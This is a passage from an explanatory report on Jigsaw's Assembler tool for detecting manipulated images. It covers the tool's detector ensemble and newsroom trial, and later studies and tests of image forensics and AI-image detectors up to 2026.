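Treating a picture as fake whenever any detector flags it would avoid this mistake, but it would also label more genuine pictures as fake. If each of the six detectors wrongly flagged 5% of genuine pictures, and their errors were unrelated, this rule would mislabel about 26% of them.

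A better rule takes account of which detectors should agree. Suppose that each of the three main splice detectors (colour and noise, Splicebuster and self-consistency) catches 80% of splices and wrongly flags 5% of genuine pictures. If their errors are unrelated, requiring at least two of them to agree catches about 90% of splices and wrongly flags only about 0.7% of genuine pictures. The gain would be smaller in practice because two of the three explicitly measure noise, and a heavily compressed picture could mislead all three at once.

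Jigsaw's ensemble model learned from examples to classify pictures as manipulated or not, using the signals from the individual detectors. Jigsaw said that the training data came "in part" from NIST's Media Forensics Challenge, a competition for software that detects altered images and video, but did not name the other sources. *Fighting Fakes* reported that Jigsaw had trained all the component detectors on the NIST data, but Jigsaw's own description applies only to the ensemble.

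Zhou and colleagues had already fine-tuned the Maryland model on an earlier NIST collection. If Assembler used that version, the model may have done unusually well on NIST's pictures, and the ensemble may have learned to give it too much weight. The final score would be a reliable probability only for sets of pictures similar to the training data, with a similar share of fakes.

### Was the ensemble more accurate?

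Cohen wrote that the ensemble's results were "on average, more accurate than any individual detector", because it could identify several types of manipulation. Jigsaw published no accuracy figures, test images or error rates to support this claim, so nobody outside the project can check it.

The claim is plausible, partly because it sets a low standard. A copy-move detector is bound to score badly on a test that mixes copy-moves, splices and generated faces, and a model that combines several specialists should beat it. The Naples group had combined detectors for a similar reason in *Image forgery detection based on the fusion of machine learning and block-matching* (2013), adding a copy-move search to catch small forgeries that its main detector missed. In *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools*, Bammey (2022) tested forensic tools on pictures with one controlled inconsistency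 at a time and also found that different tools complement each other.

But combining detectors doesn't always help. When Zhou and colleagues simply pooled the boxes drawn by separate colour and noise networks, the F1 score on the Columbia splices was 0.681, while the noise network alone scored 0.705. On COVER, a small copy-move collection, pooling scored 0.371 and the colour network alone scored 0.391. Their full model, which learned to combine the two kinds of evidence, did better than pooling on both collections, but its 0.697 on Columbia was still slightly below the noise network's score. Jigsaw's ensemble could likewise have been better than a specialist detector on average but worse on a particular type of edit, so journalists still had reason to look at the separate results.

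## The newsroom trial of Assembler and what followed, 2020 to 2026

When Jigsaw announced Assembler on 4 February 2020, it said it was testing the tool with more than a dozen news and fact-checking organisations, according to the New York Times report excerpted by beSpacific. Cohen named five of them: the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), Animal Político in Mexico, Code for Africa, Rappler in the Philippines, and Les Décodeurs, the fact-checking team of the French newspaper *Le Monde*.

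Jigsaw had no plans for a public release. The Hill's *Google parent tests free tool to help journalists spot doctored photographs* said the tool would become widely available to journalists after the tests, but Cohen did not promise this in his post. According to PetaPixel's *Powerful New Tool Helps Journalists Identify Manipulated Photos*, product manager Santiago Andrigo thought Assembler would help most when a journalist at a large news organisation received a scandalous image and was "under pressure to break the news".

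Little is known about what the testers did with the tool. None of the five seems to have published an account of the trial or a fact-check that credits Assembler. The main evidence is Jigsaw's summary of their feedback, which leaves out how many images they checked and how often the detectors were right. The Next Web described the same feedback in its report on the launch, so the feedback must come from the early trials.

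### What the testers reported

Jigsaw found that fact-checkers often had to examine kinds of images that were rare in the detectors' training data. The difficult cases included screenshots of screenshots, large pictures that had been severely shrunk, and JPEGs converted to PNG. Shrinking a picture removes much of the camera noise that several detectors relied on. Converting a JPEG to PNG keeps every pixel but loses the JPEG's compression settings, and a detector trained mainly on JPEGs may handle the new file badly.

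Jigsaw responded by collecting examples of these images to retrain the detectors and looking for additional detectors to cover cases the existing ones missed. Retraining can help a detector use faint traces, but it can't recover traces that shrinking has destroyed.

Many of the testers' pictures came from social networks and messaging apps and were small and blurry. For these, Jigsaw was adding an automatic search through TinEye, a reverse image search engine, to find a larger or sharper copy for the detectors to analyse. This only works if TinEye has already indexed a better copy, which is unlikely for the new, scandalous image that Andrigo had in mind. The best copy online might also be the genuine original of a doctored picture. Seeing both versions would help a journalist, but detectors given only the original would find nothing wrong.

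The testers also wanted to know which manipulations each detector could find. Without that information, a journalist could easily misread a low score, such as the copy-move search's score for a spliced image. Jigsaw said it was redesigning the interface to explain the detectors and their results more clearly.

Users of other forensic tools had similar complaints. In September 2020 the Broadband Commission, a United Nations body, reported that most such tools worked poorly on compressed or low-resolution media and gave results that were hard to read. Dang-Nguyen, Dierickx and colleagues interviewed 30 users of their own image checker, DeDigi, for *Report on Image Verification Tools* (2023). Some suggested adding a probability score or a map of suspicious areas. Assembler had both, but its testers still wanted more explanation. AFP fact-checkers also asked for more explanation and fewer false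 positives in a short survey about other forensic tools, according to slides published by the French research network GDR Sécurité.

### How much a warning is worth

Jigsaw never published Assembler's false positive rate, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 images, 100 of them altered, and the tool flags 80 of the altered images and 90 of the 900 genuine ones. Then only 80 of the 170 flagged images (47%) are altered, as are 20 of the 830 images it did not flag (2.4%).

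The warning is still useful, because it raises the chance that an image is altered from 10% to 47%. The tool flags 80% of altered images and 10% of genuine ones, so a flag is eight times as likely if the image is altered. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a flag are

odds before the flag × (0.80 / 0.10).

The odds were 1 to 9 before the flag and are 8 to 9 after it, which is the same 47%. If a reporter already thinks an image is as likely to be altered as not, perhaps because the sender has lied before, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 8 to 1, or 89%. This is one way to combine a detector's signal with a journalist's expertise, as Cohen recommended. It assumes the two pieces of evidence are independent. If the reporter became suspicious because of a blurred edge, and the detector reacted to the same edge, 89% is too high.

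Poor image quality makes a flag less informative. If heavy compression reduced the share of altered images caught to 50% and raised the share of genuine images flagged to 25%, a flag would only double the odds that an image was altered. In the newsroom with 100 altered images in 1,000, about 18% of flags would be correct.

### Objections to the tool

MIT Technology Review called Assembler a good step but pointed out that it did not cover video. It was also separate from the platforms where doctored images spread. Experts had recommended that companies such as Facebook and Google build detection into their own services, so they could check pictures as people uploaded them.

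False positives make that difficult. If one upload in 1,000 is altered, fewer than 1% of the warnings from the tool in the first example would be correct. A platform could use the warnings to choose images for human review, but not to remove images automatically. The Broadband Commission likewise concluded that the automated tools of the time needed human oversight.

Others objected that the tool was closed to the public. The Next Web quoted one critic, Alessandro Perilli, who wrote that ordinary people should also be able to defend themselves against manipulation. Public access would also have let forgers practise against the tool. AFP's own verification plugin, by contrast, is a free browser extension. According to Centre Borelli's *Detection of digital image forgery*, it has more than 90,000 weekly users.

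The hardest objection to answer is that people can dismiss genuine images as fake. MIT Technology Review had this worry about pictures, as Stanton did about recordings, and argued that the problem needs social and policy solutions. Assembler could not prove that a photograph was real, because a low score meant only that its detectors had found no sign of editing. Cohen acknowledged that disinformation had no "simple technological solution". His advice to combine the signals with expertise is sensible for a journalist, but it won't persuade an audience that already distrusts journalists.

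### How Assembler ended

Jigsaw does not appear to have announced that Assembler had closed. The last dated report of newsrooms testing it seems to be from the journalism institute Poynter (11 February 2020). Dang-Nguyen and colleagues found more than 50 image-analysis tools by May 2022 and named four that fact-checkers widely used, including AFP's plugin. Assembler was not one of the four, which is unsurprising for a tool with so few users.

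The latest dated mention of Assembler is Beyond the AI's online directory entry *Jigsaw Assembler* (2024), from 29 December of that year. It describes the platform in the present tense, but directories often repeat old descriptions, so this is poor evidence that anyone could still use it. Jigsaw's page about the trial has no date and describes the improvements as work in progress. There is therefore no record of when or why the project ended.

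Jigsaw moved from Alphabet into Google in February 2020, within days of the Assembler launch, and Yasmin Green became chief executive in July 2022. In January 2023 Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts, and former employees told Forbes that Jigsaw had lost between a third and a half of its team of 50. There is no evidence that the move or the layoffs ended Assembler. Jigsaw did announce the end of Perspective, its software for scoring toxic comments, saying on its website in January 2026 that the service would close after that year because demand had fallen.

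### How common are altered images?

Nicholas Dufour, who had co-written the announcement of the 2019 video dataset, and Chris Bregler, whom Cohen had thanked in the Assembler post, later worked on *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a study of which images fact-checkers deal with. Human raters classified the claims in about 136,000 English-language fact-checks from 166 websites. They counted a claim as media-based if removing the picture, video or recording would make it incoherent or much less convincing.

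About 80% of recent claims involved media. Among these, video became more common than still images in 2022 and later appeared in more than 60% of claims. This supports the objection that Assembler needed to cover video, although still images were more common in 2020.

Identifying most of the manipulated images did not require a forensic detector. The most common type was context manipulation, in which someone makes a false claim about what a picture shows, often without changing the picture. For example, someone might present a photograph of an old flood as yesterday's. Simple methods of this kind still made up the majority when data collection ended in November 2023. AI-generated images were rare until spring 2023 and then increased sharply.

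Assembler's detectors should find nothing in the flood photograph, because nobody has edited it. A journalist who took the low score as reassurance might publish the false claim. The TinEye search, which Jigsaw added to help its detectors, could find an earlier copy and show that the picture was old, so it may have been more useful than the detectors for the most common kind of deception. Overlaid text was another potential problem. Dufour and colleagues found it on many images, and it is technically an edit even if the photograph underneath is genuine.

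The study covers only claims that fact-checkers chose to investigate, so it can't show how common each type was online. It also ended before the image generators of 2024 to 2026 appeared, so the share of AI-made images may be much higher now.

### The European vera.ai project

AFP and the University of Naples Federico II, which had supplied two of Assembler's detectors, worked together again in vera.ai, a three-year project funded mainly by the European Union that began in September 2022. *Evaluation report* (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025) describes six rounds of testing with journalists and fact-checkers between October 2023 and July 2025. Verdoliva, who had worked on both of the Naples detectors, was one of the report's reviewers.

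Several of the project's tools reached the public through AFP's plugin, and their use was documented in a way that Assembler's was not. For example, the forensic detectors exposed a faked picture of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and AFP's French fact-checking site published evidence of a forgery that the detectors had found.

They also gave false positives on AFP's own photographs, including one of the actor Gérard Depardieu in Marseille and an Olympic Games picture in HEIF, a format that Apple promotes. Teyssou and colleagues explain that image forensics developed around JPEG for about 30 years, and that newer formats such as HEIF and WebP use more complex compression, which makes traces harder to detect. Assembler's testers had encountered an early version of this problem with PNG files.

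The team prioritized reducing false positives, and sometimes discarded an algorithm or retrained a model because of them. Its design guidelines recommend that a tool show its error rates and explain its results at several levels of detail, much as Assembler's testers had wanted. Newsroom guidelines generally advise journalists not to rely on a detector as their only proof.

In a survey of 72 people who used the plugin, the highest-rated feature was a tool that extracts still frames from a video, which a journalist can then use to search for earlier copies. It scored 4.44 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for the detector of AI-generated images and 3.22 for the deepfake video detector. The respondents chose to take part and many worked for fact-checking organisations, so they may not represent journalists in general. But their preference makes sense if, as *AMMeBa* found, the usual problem is a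 real picture with a false story.

Teyssou and colleagues warn that searching for an image's original may become obsolete as a way to check it, because a picture made by AI often has no traceable origin.

### Google's chatbots and watermarks

By 2025 many people were asking chatbots whether pictures were real. In *AI's blind spot*, Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) reported for AFP on a viral image that seemed to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. Google's AI Mode, a chatbot in its search engine, wrongly called the image authentic. AFP traced it to a web developer who had made it with Google's image generator, Nano Banana. In another case, Google's Gemini had generated a picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, and both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot called it real.

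These failures show that a company's chatbot can't always recognise pictures from the same company's generator. A chatbot trained mainly on language may judge whether a scene looks plausible, which is little help when the generator is designed to make plausible scenes. AFP selected these cases, so they don't show how often chatbots are wrong.

A watermark avoids some of this guesswork. Google's generators add an invisible pattern, SynthID, to the pixels of each picture, and a matching program can look for it. Finding the pattern is good evidence that Google's software made or edited the picture, but a picture without it may still have been made with another company's generator or altered with ordinary editing software. Visible watermarks are easier to remove. In 2026, the news-rating company NewsGuard edited pictures with Gemini for a test of detectors and cropped out the visible mark.

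### NewsGuard's test of public detectors, 2026

For that test, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, ran 15 genuine images related to the US-Iran war through five public detectors of AI-generated images. They counted a score of 50% or more as "AI-generated". ScamAI wrongly flagged six of the 15 images, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine flagged none. Overall, ten of the 75 results were wrong, or 13.3%.

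With only 15 images, the differences between tools are uncertain. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of genuine pictures would have about a one in five chance of getting all 15 right. NewsGuard also used the free or cheapest version of each tool.

The team then used AI to change the meaning of each picture, for example by adding smoke to suggest that someone had destroyed a nuclear facility. AI or Not detected all 15 of these fakes, ZeroGPT 14, ScamAI 12 and Sightengine five. Hive also did worse than the first three. Sightengine and Hive were therefore the weakest on altered images, although they had made no mistakes on genuine ones. AI or Not did well on both, so this trade-off was avoidable.

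A third set contained the same pictures with better lighting and a blurred background. ScamAI flagged 93% of these as AI-generated, but Hive and Sightengine flagged only 27%. The right answer is debatable, because AI had changed the pictures but not what they showed. Sightengine's founder said its basic model looks for images that are wholly AI-made or heavily edited, while ScamAI's co-founder said his company's model counts even a filter as manipulation.

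This ambiguity had already caused trouble outside the test. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café after false rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or injured him. Users of X then shared a Hive result that gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, and some claimed this proved he was dead. Other pictures of the same café confirmed the video was genuine. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit had blurred the background and misled the detector.
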